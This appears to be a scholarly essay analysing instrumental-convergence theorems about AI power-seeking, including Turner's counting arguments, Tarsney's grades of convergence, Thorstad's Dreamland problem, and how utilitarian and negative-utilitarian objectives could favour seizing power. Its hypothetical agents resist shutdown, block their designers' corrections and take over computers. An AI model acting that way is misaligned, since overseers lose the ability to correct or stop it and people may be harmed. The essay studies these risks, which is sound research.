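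Ties make no difference if the maximizer breaks them at random. The objective that only rules out one disaster permits shutdown in nine of its ten versions. In each of those nine, the maximizer picks shutdown from nine equally good outcomes one time in nine, so the average chance of shutdown across all ten versions is again one in ten.

The rules in the table range from one that achieves the best possible result to one that achieves the worst, but the average chance of shutdown is the same for all of them because it depends only on shutdown being one of ten outcomes. The count therefore does not measure optimization strength.

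In this example, stronger optimization makes the choice depend more on the content of the objective, which is the opposite of what the argument's conclusion suggests. If an objective ranks shutdown highest, a maximizer always shuts down, while a satisficer does so one time in five. A random chooser shuts down one time in ten whatever its objective. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that such objectives are rare in the orbit, but this reply relies on the fifth premise, that what holds for most objectives can be expected of the one the designers choose.

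A designer who wants a weaker optimizer to accept shutdown more often has to break the symmetry. One way is to tell a satisficer to shut down whenever no option reaches its threshold. With a threshold of 11, it would then shut down under every assignment of the values 1 to 10. (Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer has no such default and picks nothing.)

A quantilizer can break the symmetry through its *base distribution*, which sets each option's weight before the agent considers its objective. The result in the table assumes all ten outcomes have equal weight. Suppose instead that shutdown has half the weight, perhaps because people usually comply when someone asks them to stop, and that the nine running outcomes share the rest equally. A quantilizer that draws from the best half of this distribution picks shutdown with probability (v − 1)/9 when shutdown has value v. The average over the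 orbit is then one-half instead of one-tenth. This increase comes from the extra weight on shutdown, and weakening the optimization alone would have left the average at one-tenth.

### Reaching more outcomes

The table assumes that every rule can bring about any outcome it picks, but real agents vary greatly in this ability. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the difference by contrasting turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. A driver who turns the wheel at random will probably end up in a ditch, no matter how many towns the roads lead to.

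Turner and colleagues illustrate how learning changes what an agent can reach, using the variant of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows. The agent starts in a state with an astronomical number of actions, half leading left and half right. From the left-hand state, half of the actions lead to one final outcome and half to another. From the right-hand state, almost every action leads to a third outcome, but only one leads to a fourth and only one to a fifth.

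At first, the agent knows nothing about this environment and acts at random. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, its expected reward is 1/2. It soon learns to reach the three common outcomes, which raises its expected reward to 3/4, the average of the best of three uniform rewards. Finding the two rare actions could take longer than any reasonable training period. If the agent finds them, it can choose among all five outcomes, and its POWER at the start rises to 5/6.

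Learning also changes which direction gives the agent more power. While the agent knows only the common outcomes, the left-hand state offers two of them and the right-hand state one, so going left gives more power. Once it knows all five outcomes, going right does, because the right-hand state offers three.

The number of outcomes an agent can reach affects the ten-outcome count in the same way. If a maximizer knows how to bring about shutdown and only one running outcome, shutdown is the better of the two in half of all assignments. If it can bring about three running outcomes, shutdown is best in a quarter of assignments, and if it can bring about all nine, in a tenth. An agent that becomes more capable in this sense will resist shutdown under more objectives.

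Turner and Tadepalli make a similar argument about leaving the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. They consider reward functions over what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the room, because the player can then reach other rooms and have different scores and inventories, so most of these reward functions make leaving the best choice. But the 2015 learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the room, and no change to the rewards could make it do so. A better explorer can learn to fetch a sword from another room when the sword earns more reward than the key in the first room. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for exploration, can find much more of the level, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be more retargetable still.

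They acknowledge that they are speculating when they claim that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable. The claim is plausible because a training method is useful partly because people can redirect it from one task to another. In 2022, they used the same reasoning to explain why the agents of the time seemed safe. They argued that these agents had an incentive to stay switched on but could not learn the complicated actions this would require. That explanation gives no reason to expect more capable agents to be safe.

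Applying the theory to trained systems also requires a further assumption. One suggestion is that a highly capable agent may pursue goals represented inside its network, and that different reward functions would train different goals into it. If so, changing the reward function would redirect the agent's behaviour even if the agent does not pursue reward itself. This is a possible reply to Turner's later objection that reward functions are not goals, but the theorems do not establish how internal goals depend on rewards.

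### Pushing an incomplete objective too far

Optimization strength also increases the harm an agent does when its objective is wrong. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L features of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. More of any feature is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot keeps increasing its objective until it can increase it no further.

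One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They value the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the squares at 100 or less. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the system's objective includes only those two.

Suppose that no feature can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so the designers' total is 16. The system is scored only on revenue and engagement. If it shifts resources evenly towards them, the designers' total first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four features stand at 5. Stopping there would be best for the designers. But the system's own score is then only 10, and it can raise this to about 14.1 by reducing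 diversity and well-being to zero. The designers' total then also falls to about 14.1, below the 16 they started with.

Theorem 1 generalizes the ending by showing that, if the process settles down, every feature the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above that level, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the objective includes, so it would not yet have reached its best result.

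How bad this is depends on how low the omitted features can go. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no feature can grow or shrink forever while utility stays at or above u. When this condition holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough, completely optimizing any incomplete objective pushes the person's utility down to u or lower, however low u is.

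The proof uses the same trade. Some state scores highest by the robot's objective among the feasible states at least as good as u. From that state, the robot can still raise its score by reducing an omitted feature and increasing one that the objective includes. No state in the set scores higher, so the new state must be outside the set and therefore worse than u.

An objective with a small error can also lead an agent to collect power for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment in which an agent can pass through an instrumental goal, such as having money, on the way to a terminal goal, which is what its designers want. Reaching the terminal goal brings a large reward of M but then commits the agent to a long spell in an ordinary state. If this spell lasts 99 steps and brings no reward, the agent averages M/100 per step by pursuing the terminal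 goal. If the designers mistakenly attach a reward of M/20 to the instrumental goal, the agent does better by staying there forever and never reaching the terminal goal.

Marklund and colleagues claim that a safe objective would need a prohibitive amount of information. To quantify this, they model the designers' true reward function and the agent's reward function as random quantities and measure in bits how much information the two share. If the designers communicate what they want in a message of fixed length, such as a data set of human choices between outcomes, the message must contain at least that many bits.

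Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first is the best result the designers can expect from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or of their wishes. The second is the best result they can expect from an agent that knows the environment but optimizes a reward function unrelated to their wishes. The paper assumes that the second is far worse than the first.

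For example, an agent that writes code for an electricity grid does no harm if it does nothing. If it acts at random, it will almost never produce a change that the operators accept. Like the driver who turns the wheel at random, it lacks the skill to reach most of the disastrous outcomes. Choosing at random among *outcomes* would be much more dangerous, because most outcomes are worth little to people. This is why random behaviour can be safe in their model even though the random chooser in the ten-outcome table keeps running nine times out of ten.

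These results give designers good reason to fear strong optimization of a wrong objective, but the objective's content still matters. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the damage depends on what the objective omits, and an objective that fully represented the person's preferences would be safe to optimize completely. In the example with the instrumental goal, a mistaken reward one-twentieth the size of the correct one is enough to turn an agent that uses resources into one that hoards them. Both getting the content right and the difficulty of doing so therefore matter more as the agent becomes stronger.

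Both general results also apply to fixed objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the person can revise the robot's objective at regular intervals, based on the current division of resources, the robot can produce value even under pessimistic assumptions about its behaviour. Marklund and colleagues assume that, once the designers' wishes are given, the agent's reward function contains no further information about the environment. This excludes designers who watch what an agent does and adjust its objective to the situation. A very capable agent might be able to prevent such corrections, and it would have a reason to do so if it optimizes its present objective.

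### When convergence predicts most

Tarsney approaches the second premise from decision theory. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and it always maximizes expected utility. He treats this maximizing as an assumption about how a rational agent chooses means to its ends, and he is sceptical of arguments that sufficiently optimized agents must maximize expected utility. Omohundro's argument from the agent that drives in circles is of that general kind.

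Tarsney's randomly drawn utility functions have to meet three conditions. Swapping the utilities of outcomes must not change how likely a function is, no range of utility functions may be ruled out in advance, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. He then distinguishes three grades of convergence. Suppose that an agent can choose between two positions, one of which ranks higher than the other by some measure of power:

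- Convergence is *weak* if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other.
- It is *strict* if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- It is *absolute* if the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

Each must hold for every way of drawing utility functions that meets his conditions.

The grade depends on how one position is more powerful than the other. Tarsney compares the *lotteries* available from each, the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that the other does and others too, convergence is strict. The extra lotteries never leave the agent worse off, but it may have no use for them. If the more powerful position extends the available lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might, convergence is absolute. Any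 agent with preferences among the outcomes can then do strictly better there, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

Survival fits this pattern with some idealization. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually obtain the same one by doing nothing. But an objective can distinguish between sitting still and letting the owner switch the agent off, in which case doing nothing is not a substitute for shutdown.

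Convergence is weaker when one position offers only a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, plus some extras. Suppose an agent can go up and get outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If it goes down, it can choose probabilities of either 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first lower lottery is the upper one with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second is an extra. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the reverse preference goes down, with or without the extra lottery. Since the two preferences are equally likely, so are the two choices.

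Some positions cannot be ranked by power at all. Imagine ten outcomes and two kinds of control over them. One lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from eliminating it, but at most 11/12 from the other kind of control. An agent that wants only one particular outcome gets 1/9 from elimination and 1/4 from raising the probability of that outcome. Tarsney proves that, because of cases like this, no complete ranking of positions by power can be convergent, even in a modest sense. In such cases, which position an agent seeks depends on whether its objective is easy or hard to satisfy.

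The exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected-utility maximizer, whatever its utility function, because absolute power lets it obtain its favourite outcome. Perfect certainty is unrealistic, but a small loss of control makes only a small difference to expected utility, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most predictive for agents that have a good chance of reaching such a position. Such agents may still pass it up if they already expect a very good result without it, or if seeking it would mean giving up too much.

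Optimization strength can matter because it may put near-absolute power within an agent's reach. But strength is relative to the agent's surroundings. If future agents live among many others of comparable ability, even the strongest may have no realistic chance of controlling most outcomes, and trying may be risky or may rule out things they want. In that case, Tarsney thinks, knowing that power is a convergent goal may help relatively little in predicting what they will do.

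## Which kinds of objective the theorems leave out

The argument's third premise is that moral objectives are of the kind that the theorems count. Someone who says an objective "escapes" the theorems, and so is a counterexample, could mean three different things.

The objective might be a minority objective, which the theorems cover, such as one that ranks shutdown highest in the ten-outcome example. It might instead be an *excluded objective*, a kind the theorems do not cover, so they imply nothing about whether an agent with that objective would seek power. Or someone might have worked out that an agent with this objective would not seek power in a particular environment.

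Only the last kind of finding gives any assurance, and only for the environment in question. A minority objective can favour the low-power option in one situation and the high-power option in another. For example, a robot whose objective ranks being switched off above everything else will shut down if given a free choice. But if its owner keeps switching it back on, the robot has a reason to stop him, and it may need resources to do so.

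Kinds of objective that the theorems leave out may still lead to power-seeking. The symmetries that Turner and colleagues require are only sufficient conditions, so the tendency can persist without them. In the ten-outcome example, it persists even when a 1 per cent chance of landing in the wrong running outcome breaks the symmetry.

A critic of the theorems described a more troubling case in a forum discussion. A chatbot sells things to customers, and its reward is the money they pay. Every sequence of messages it could send leaves the world in a different state. No message closes off more states than any other, so no message is best for most reward functions. But the best message for this chatbot's reward might be one that takes over the customer's computer and then many others. Turner replied that the environment contains no general tendency towards such messages, but he accepted that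 the best policy for that particular reward function might be very complicated. The theorems therefore neither predict a takeover here nor rule one out.

### What the objective scores

The same environment can produce a strong tendency to stay on, or none, depending on what objectives assign values to. For example, suppose an agent that controls a lamp first chooses between off and on, then twice chooses between left and right. If it chose on, left turns the lamp red and right turns it green. If it chose off, the lamp stays dark whatever it chooses later.

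A *history-based objective* scores whole sequences of actions and observations. After choosing either off or on, the agent can still go left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right, so there are four off histories and four on histories. Eight different values can be assigned to these eight histories in 8! = 40,320 ways, and exactly half of them put the highest value on an off history. This is because swapping the value of each off history with that of the matching on history turns every objective that favours off into one that favours on, and vice versa, so every orbit splits evenly.

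Now suppose that objectives score only what the agent observes. The four off histories all look the same, because the lamp is dark throughout, so off leads to one outcome and on still leads to four. There are 5! = 120 ways to assign five different values to these outcomes. On is the better choice in 96 of them and off in the other 24. This four-to-one ratio agrees with the n-to-one ratio in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which Turner had already stated for optimal policies in the blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*.

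An objective might also score only the lamp's final colour. Off still leads to one outcome, but on leads to just two, red and green.

| What the objective scores | Outcomes after off | Outcomes after on | Share favouring on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| All observations | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The final observation | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

The differences grow quickly with the size of the environment. In Turner's example, an agent looks at a black-and-white screen and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. Flipping the first pixel at the first step "kills" the agent. With a four-pixel screen, dying leads to one sequence of observations, while flipping the second pixel instead leaves 4^49, or about 3 × 10^29, possible sequences. If rewards attach to states and the agent maximizes its average reward, only the final screen matters. A living agent has sixteen possible final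 screens and a dead agent has one, so the guaranteed share that favours survival is 16/17. For history-based objectives, the fatal flip is as likely to be best as any other single flip.

Turner inferred that an agent with a randomly chosen objective over observations might be far more dangerous than one with a randomly chosen reward function. He also found that the counting argument needs only a finite set of lotteries over outcomes and an agent that maximizes expected utility. This removes two restrictions on the 2021 theorems, which required a Markov decision process and an agent that can see the whole state of its environment. It also makes the choice of what counts as an outcome more important.

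The even split for history-based objectives depends on treating an agent that is off as still choosing actions. Turner's posts treat shutdown this way, as the lamp example does. In the pixel example, a dead agent's flips no longer change what it sees, but it goes on choosing pixels, and an objective can assign different values to those ineffective choices. This describes an agent disconnected from its motors better than one whose power has been cut. If an agent that is off takes no further actions, off leads to one history of actions and observations, on leads to four, and the share of objectives that favour on returns to four in five. Anyone who relies on history-based objectives to block the counting argument therefore has to explain why a switched-off machine should count as acting.

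The distinction between objectives over states and objectives over histories also depends on what the environment records. If the state includes a complete log of the agent's actions, as in the chatbot's world, each history ends in a different state, and an objective over states can score anything that an objective over histories can. Conversely, an objective over histories may ignore most of their content. Knowing whether an objective is about states or conduct is therefore not enough to tell whether the counting argument applies. One also has to know which differences the environment records and which of them the objective can depend on.

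### Coherent preferences and arbitrary behaviour

Omohundro's argument that machines will come to maximize expected utility draws on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions, including that they are never circular, then the agent chooses as though it maximized the expected value of some utility function. The theorem alone does not show that any coherent agent will probably seek power.

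Turner examined this inference by counting sets of preferences instead of utility functions. Relabelling the outcomes in a coherent set of preferences relabels the matching utility function in the same way, so the two counts give the same ratio. Four-fifths of the coherent preferences over what the lamp agent observes favour on, but only half of those over its full histories do. Treating coherence as evidence that an agent will keep itself running therefore requires assuming that its preferences are about what happens and not about which actions it took.

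Omohundro's example of the agent that drives in circles also depends on the assumption that the agent cares only about where it ends up. If the agent values the driving itself, the trip doesn't waste fuel.

In fact, some history-based objective makes any behaviour optimal. Take any policy π and define

u(h) = 1 if π could produce the history h, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

For any policy π, an objective can assign 1 to every full history in which the agent follows π and 0 to every other history, which makes π optimal. Such an objective exists for an agent that shuts itself down, one that conquers the world, and one that twitches. If we assign values to full histories at random, the best policy will usually look like random twitching, since every sequence of actions is equally likely to have the highest value.

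A defender of the argument can object that this makes the exemption of history-based objectives worthless. If such objectives can fit any behaviour, the fact that most of them do not favour power is uninformative. Nobody would give a machine an arbitrary objective of this sort. If the lamp agent made 50 choices between left and right instead of two, the objective would need a separate value for each of the about 10^15 sequences that can follow "on". Designers write short rules, so the relevant question is what happens when an objective has to be short.

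One researcher drew the opposite lesson from the same mathematics. A program that acts on coin tosses is very simple to build, but any utility function that fits its behaviour has to record the result of every toss. An agent can therefore be simple even if the utility function that describes it is very complicated. He concluded that short utility functions may be a poor guide to the agents people will build, since a machine might follow simple rules without having a simple goal. This is a good reason for caution about the second premise, that strong optimizers act as the theorems describe. It has less force when the machine does choose actions by how well they score, because a person or a training process had to supply the scores.

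### Objectives built from a few features

People usually reward a machine for a handful of things that they can observe. Pac-Man earns points for the dots it eats, a football program for touchdowns and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are measured features of the state s, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on set how much each feature is worth. Most rearrangements of an ordinary reward function do not have this form. For example, swapping the values of two arbitrary screens in Pac-Man's scoring gives a rule that rewards dots with an arbitrary exception on one screen. Turner therefore proposed testing whether realistic objectives favour power by swapping the weights and leaving the features unchanged.

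Considering only objectives that depend on certain features of an outcome can strengthen the tendency for the best action to be the one that keeps more options open. Suppose a patient agent can go left to either of two places, both marked with a triangle, or right to any of three places, two marked with a circle and one with a star. If each place can have its own value, going right is best for three-fifths of the objectives that give all five places different values. If only the shape matters, there is one shape on the left and two on the right, so going right is best for two-thirds of the objectives that give all three shapes different values.

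Other features remove the tendency. Suppose the lamp agent's objective depends only on whether the lamp is lit or dark. Being on and being off then each lead to a single distinguishable outcome, so the four-to-one majority becomes an even split. In a much larger environment, where a running agent can reach a thousand outcomes and an agent that is off can reach only one, the same feature would reduce a thousand-to-one majority to an even split.

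The features may also make the counting argument inapplicable. Suppose the lamp agent earns a points each time the lamp shows red and b points each time it shows green. Off gives 0 points, and on gives the agent a choice of 2a, a + b or 2b. If either weight is positive, the agent does best to choose on, and if both are negative, it does best to choose off. Swapping a and b never changes how many of the weights are positive, so all objectives in an orbit rank on and off the same way. The counting argument fails because no swap turns an objective that favours off into one that favours on. The agent still has a reason to stay on if its designer gives either colour a positive weight.

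Turner makes a similar argument about *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players gather resources and fight. He imagines a program whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If all the weights are negative, the program should learn to throw its resources away and be indifferent to losing. If at least one weight is positive, and the program learns well enough, it should gather as much of that resource as it can, which requires it to survive. Both conclusions follow from the objective itself, without counting objectives.

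The defender's reply to the charge of triviality partly succeeds. Realistic objectives have few features, and many of those features reward something a machine can produce only while it is running, which makes staying on useful. This is true for both a paperclip counter and a machine scored on cured patients, but only because of what their objectives reward. An objective with different content might not make staying on useful. In the lamp example, an objective made up entirely of penalties favours being off, provided that the penalized colours appear only when the agent is on.

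An objective can also depend on a few features of the agent's own actions, as a duty not to lie does. Suppose the lamp agent's score depends on how often it chooses left, and it takes no further actions once it is off. If choosing left earns points, the agent does best to choose on and then go left twice. If choosing left loses points, its best score is 0, which it can get by choosing off or by choosing on and then going right twice, so its objective favors neither. This objective is short and practical to write down, so it is a counterexample to the complaint that only absurdly long objectives over histories avoid the general tendency.

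### Restricted sets, fixed responses, indifference and short horizons

The swapping argument assumes that the agent could also have the swapped objective. To apply the argument to a limited set of plausible objectives, Turner requires that whenever a plausible objective favours the smaller set of outcomes, its swapped versions are plausible too. Suppose that in the ten-outcome example the designers might give the machine one particular objective that ranks shutdown highest. If all nine swapped versions are also possible, nine of these ten objectives favour running. If only three are possible, three favour running and one favours shutdown. If none are, the theorems guarantee nothing. Thorstad doubts that a carefully trained agent could easily have ended up with swapped values at all.

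The theorems also leave out decision procedures that do not respond to their objective, since swapping values cannot change what they do. The care robot might have a circuit that cuts its motors whenever someone says "stop", whatever its reward function or plans. But this exemption covers only the circuit, and the robot's planner still responds to rewards. The planner might keep the robot out of earshot if that scores more, so the robot as a whole may still act to avoid shutdown.

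If an objective gives every outcome the same value, every action is optimal, so the theorems give no information about what the agent will do. Such an indifferent agent won't necessarily accept shutdown, because it may choose at random, like the agent in the ten-outcome example, which usually keeps running.

Finally, an agent may look only one step ahead. The count then favours neither off nor on in the lamp example, as in the ten-outcome example when γ is close to 0.

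An old experiment in computer chess illustrates how the tendency appears as an agent looks further ahead. A chess program usually searches through possible moves and then evaluates the positions it reaches. Experimenters replaced the evaluation with random numbers and made the program play against itself at different search depths. Searching one move ahead amounted to choosing a legal move at random. Deeper searches consistently beat shallower ones, even though the numbers had nothing to do with chess, a result known as the Beal effect. The deeper searches tended to choose moves that gave their pieces more mobility, because positions with more continuations offer more chances of finding a high number. Mobility is also an advantage in chess, so this preference helped them win.

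A short horizon does not guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown, either. If the care robot considers only the next hour, it expects 1 point if it stays on and half a point if it is switched off, so it will stop the woman's son from reaching the switch if doing so loses it no points. One-step agents have no general tendency to resist shutdown, but this one resists because its objective rewards what it does in the next hour.

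### Dreamland and the division of states

All these counts start from a given list of outcomes. Thorstad shows how much they depend on that list with a case he calls the Dreamland Problem. It begins with an environment from the 2021 paper in which an agent can move into a left-hand room, move into a right-hand room or enter a permanent shutdown state. The right-hand room has more options than the left-hand room, and both have more than shutdown, so for most reward functions the theorems rank the right-hand room first, the left-hand room second and shutdown last.

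Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The same theorem used to show that agents tend to avoid shutdown then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal, however patient the agent is.

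The ten-outcome example can show the size of the effect. If we split the single shutdown outcome into k harmless ones that the agent can choose between, the share of objectives that favour running falls from 9/10 to

9/(9 + k)

With nine harmless outcomes, half of objectives favour running, but with 27, only a quarter do. The people whom the machine might harm would notice no difference between a machine that is off and one that is doing something harmless.

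Thorstad poses a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, then designers could easily remove the danger the theorems identify by teaching agents about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would recognize that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but he points out that it gives up the style of argument behind the original conclusion. If an agent would treat a large network of harmless states much as it treats a single shutdown state, then the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence of whether the agent will avoid it.

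The first option is more of a problem for Thorstad than he suggests, because Dreamland is safe only by stipulation. On a real computer, someone can cut the power to the sheep-counting program. An agent that valued some dreams more than others would have a reason to secure its power supply before entering Dreamland. Dreamland would then be another future that requires a running machine, and designers would still have the problem they had hoped to solve.

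Turner had already defended something close to the first option in a discussion of Pac-Man. A critic had suggested that the screen on which a ghost catches Pac-Man might have an astronomical number of variants. Turner agreed that if reward functions could distinguish that many game-over screens, optimal policies would tend to die at once. But he argued that once the designers have settled what the agent can observe and do, the workings of the world determine the number of distinct states, not the designers' preferences, and that actual agents do not face that many distinct game-over screens.

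A second participant replied that this only moved the choice earlier, because someone still has to decide what the agent can observe. A designer could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught by the ghost, and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost would then have no advantage in the count. Turner's answer is good enough for predicting how a particular machine will behave when its sensors and actions are known, but not for drawing conclusions about machines in general before anyone has designed them.

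Dividing states more finely does not change the ratio of options between two sides if it multiplies both by the same factor. One option against n gives the same ratio as two against 2n. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* gives this as one reason why the results do not depend on the precision of an agent's sensors. A reader of the post objected that the ratio changes if we split only one outcome. An agent with a detailed model of one part of the world and a crude model of the rest would then appear to have most of its options in the part it modeled in detail. Turner conceded the point and said this was why he had called the passage only the start of a theory.

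A more principled way to decide what counts as one outcome is to look at which features the objective gives weight to. If it gives no weight to the number of sheep, all of Dreamland is a single outcome for that objective, and counting outcomes no longer favours going in. Defenders can use this to support the second reply, that the states of Dreamland are too much alike to count separately.

Grouping together outcomes that an objective values equally can also reduce the number of distinct outcomes on the running side of the comparison. Suppose the nine running outcomes are nine ways of arranging a warehouse. An objective that depends only on whether anyone gets hurt values all the injury-free arrangements equally, and it values shutdown just as highly if that injures nobody either. The nine-to-one majority requires objectives that value the nine arrangements differently but treat all the ways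 of being idle alike. This is reasonable for many commercial tasks, since a warehouse owner cares where the boxes end up and not what the robot computes while idle. Whether it is reasonable for a moral objective depends on which differences between futures the objective treats as morally important.

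## Moral objectives about how the world turns out

Many moral theories rank outcomes by how well people fare in them. Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being, while other theorists give special weight to suffering, to the worst off, to equality or to a decent minimum. An objective built on any of these theories gives a value to every final outcome, so it has the format of the objectives counted in the theorems, and the third premise holds for it. But the theories differ about what is valuable, so a machine's reasons to keep running depend on which theory its objective is built on.

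### Five rankings of the same outcomes

Suppose the machine in the ten-outcome example runs the water supply and the clinic in a valley where only two people live, Ana and Ben. The table shows how they fare for the rest of their lives if the machine shuts down, and in three of the nine outcomes it can bring about if it keeps running. Well-being is net of suffering. None of the other six outcomes ranks first or ties for first on any of these measures. In the "painless end", the machine kills both people in their sleep, so their remaining well-being is zero.

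| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Total | Sum of square roots | Suffering | Gap | Shortfall below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Boom | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Shared gains | 9 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Painless end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

### Total welfare and priority to the worst off

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defines traditional utilitarianism as the view that an act is right exactly when no alternative open to the agent would produce a greater total of well-being. If wᵢ(x) is person i's well-being in outcome x, the objective is

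V(x) = w₁(x) + w₂(x) + …

This ranks the boom first, even though Ben gets nothing from it. Extra resources remain useful as long as they can produce more well-being for somebody, and the sum includes people who do not exist yet, so only physical limits set a point at which more power stops being useful. A machine that had made the valley as happy as possible could go on to create happy beings elsewhere. Knutsson quotes a hopeful version of this future from the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot.

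According to the *priority view*, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy, happy child and another with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city where the other could get special treatment. The suburb offers the larger gain, but Nagel considers it more urgent to help the child who is worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines the view by a sum of transformed well-being:

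V(x) = g(w₁(x)) + g(w₂(x)) + …

Here g is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so more well-being always raises it, but by less and less. The square root is one such function. Suppose the suburb would raise the healthy child's well-being from 16 to 36, and the city would raise the other child's from 0 to 9. The square root rises by 2 in the suburb and by 3 in the city, so the family should choose the city. In the valley, this objective ranks shared gains first.

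Because g always rises, a machine with this objective would take any gain that involved no risk or loss, just as a utilitarian one would. The two can differ over risky gains. Let g(w) = w/(1 + w), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it, and suppose that Ana's well-being is 99. The machine could try a treatment that would double her well-being but has a 1 per cent chance of killing her. Under the utilitarian sum, the treatment raises expected value from 99 to about 196. Under the priority view with this g, it lowers expected value from 0.990 to about 0.985, so the machine would not try it. A bounded g therefore gives a machine less reason to make dangerous attempts to gain power when the people it serves are already doing well.

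Under either objective, shutdown is best only if running the machine would make things worse overall, for instance because it uses energy that people need more.

### Least suffering and the painless end

Negative utilitarianism, in the form Knutsson discusses, requires only that we minimize suffering. If sᵢ(x) is person i's suffering in outcome x, the objective is

V(x) = −(s₁(x) + s₂(x) + …)

This can never exceed zero, but that limit does not mean that a machine with this objective will do very little, or do its work and then stop. If it does nothing, Ana and Ben have no clinic and suffer more than they would with its help. The only outcome in the table with no suffering is the one in which the machine kills them both.

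R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, raised this problem for the philosopher Karl Popper, who had proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive is certain to suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism would therefore make it the ruler's duty to use the weapon, an act Smart thought plainly wicked.

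Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and allow no tyranny, and a "benevolent world-exploder" might count as a tyrant. Smart replied that tyranny is bad largely because of the misery it causes in the long run, and that there would be no long run after the explosion. If the two principles are independent of the duty to minimize suffering, they conflict with it, and Smart thought anyone who took that duty seriously would have to override them.

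The ruler already has the weapon, but a machine with this objective would have to acquire one, keep people from disarming it and stay switched on until it had finished. An objective that sounds modest and compassionate can thus favour extreme power-seeking.

Knutsson lists several reasons why killing everyone might not minimize suffering in practice. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, many of which suffer, and nobody would be left to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. Surviving humans might also reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, though they might also spread it to other planets. Negative utilitarians also have tactical reasons to accommodate what other people want, since cooperation makes them more likely to achieve their most important goals.

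These considerations may save Ana and Ben, but none of them gives the machine a reason to be passive. If wild animals suffer, the machine has a reason to stay and help them. If sentient life could evolve again after an extinction, the machine has a reason to guard the empty planet.

Philosophers have often used Smart's case to argue for traditional utilitarianism over negative utilitarianism. Knutsson denies that the case supports this, because traditional utilitarianism has similar implications. Suppose someone could kill everyone and replace them with beings who had more suffering but a greater sum of well-being. Traditional utilitarianism would recommend the killing, and negative utilitarianism would forbid it. Knutsson suggests that a highly capable AI with something like traditional utilitarian values might use people as raw material or fuel for creating happier beings. He expects a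 comparison with the priority view to give much the same result.

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to escape the objection by having negative utilitarians count frustrated needs instead of suffering. The need not to suffer is only one of these needs. According to *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator*, he expects this wider basis to block the inference that someone should end the lives of people who suffer. Even if it does, people's needs are still frustrated every day, and a machine that could meet more of them would still have a use for more power.

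### Equality

Some egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself. For two people, an objective that measured only this would be

V(x) = −|w₁(x) − w₂(x)|

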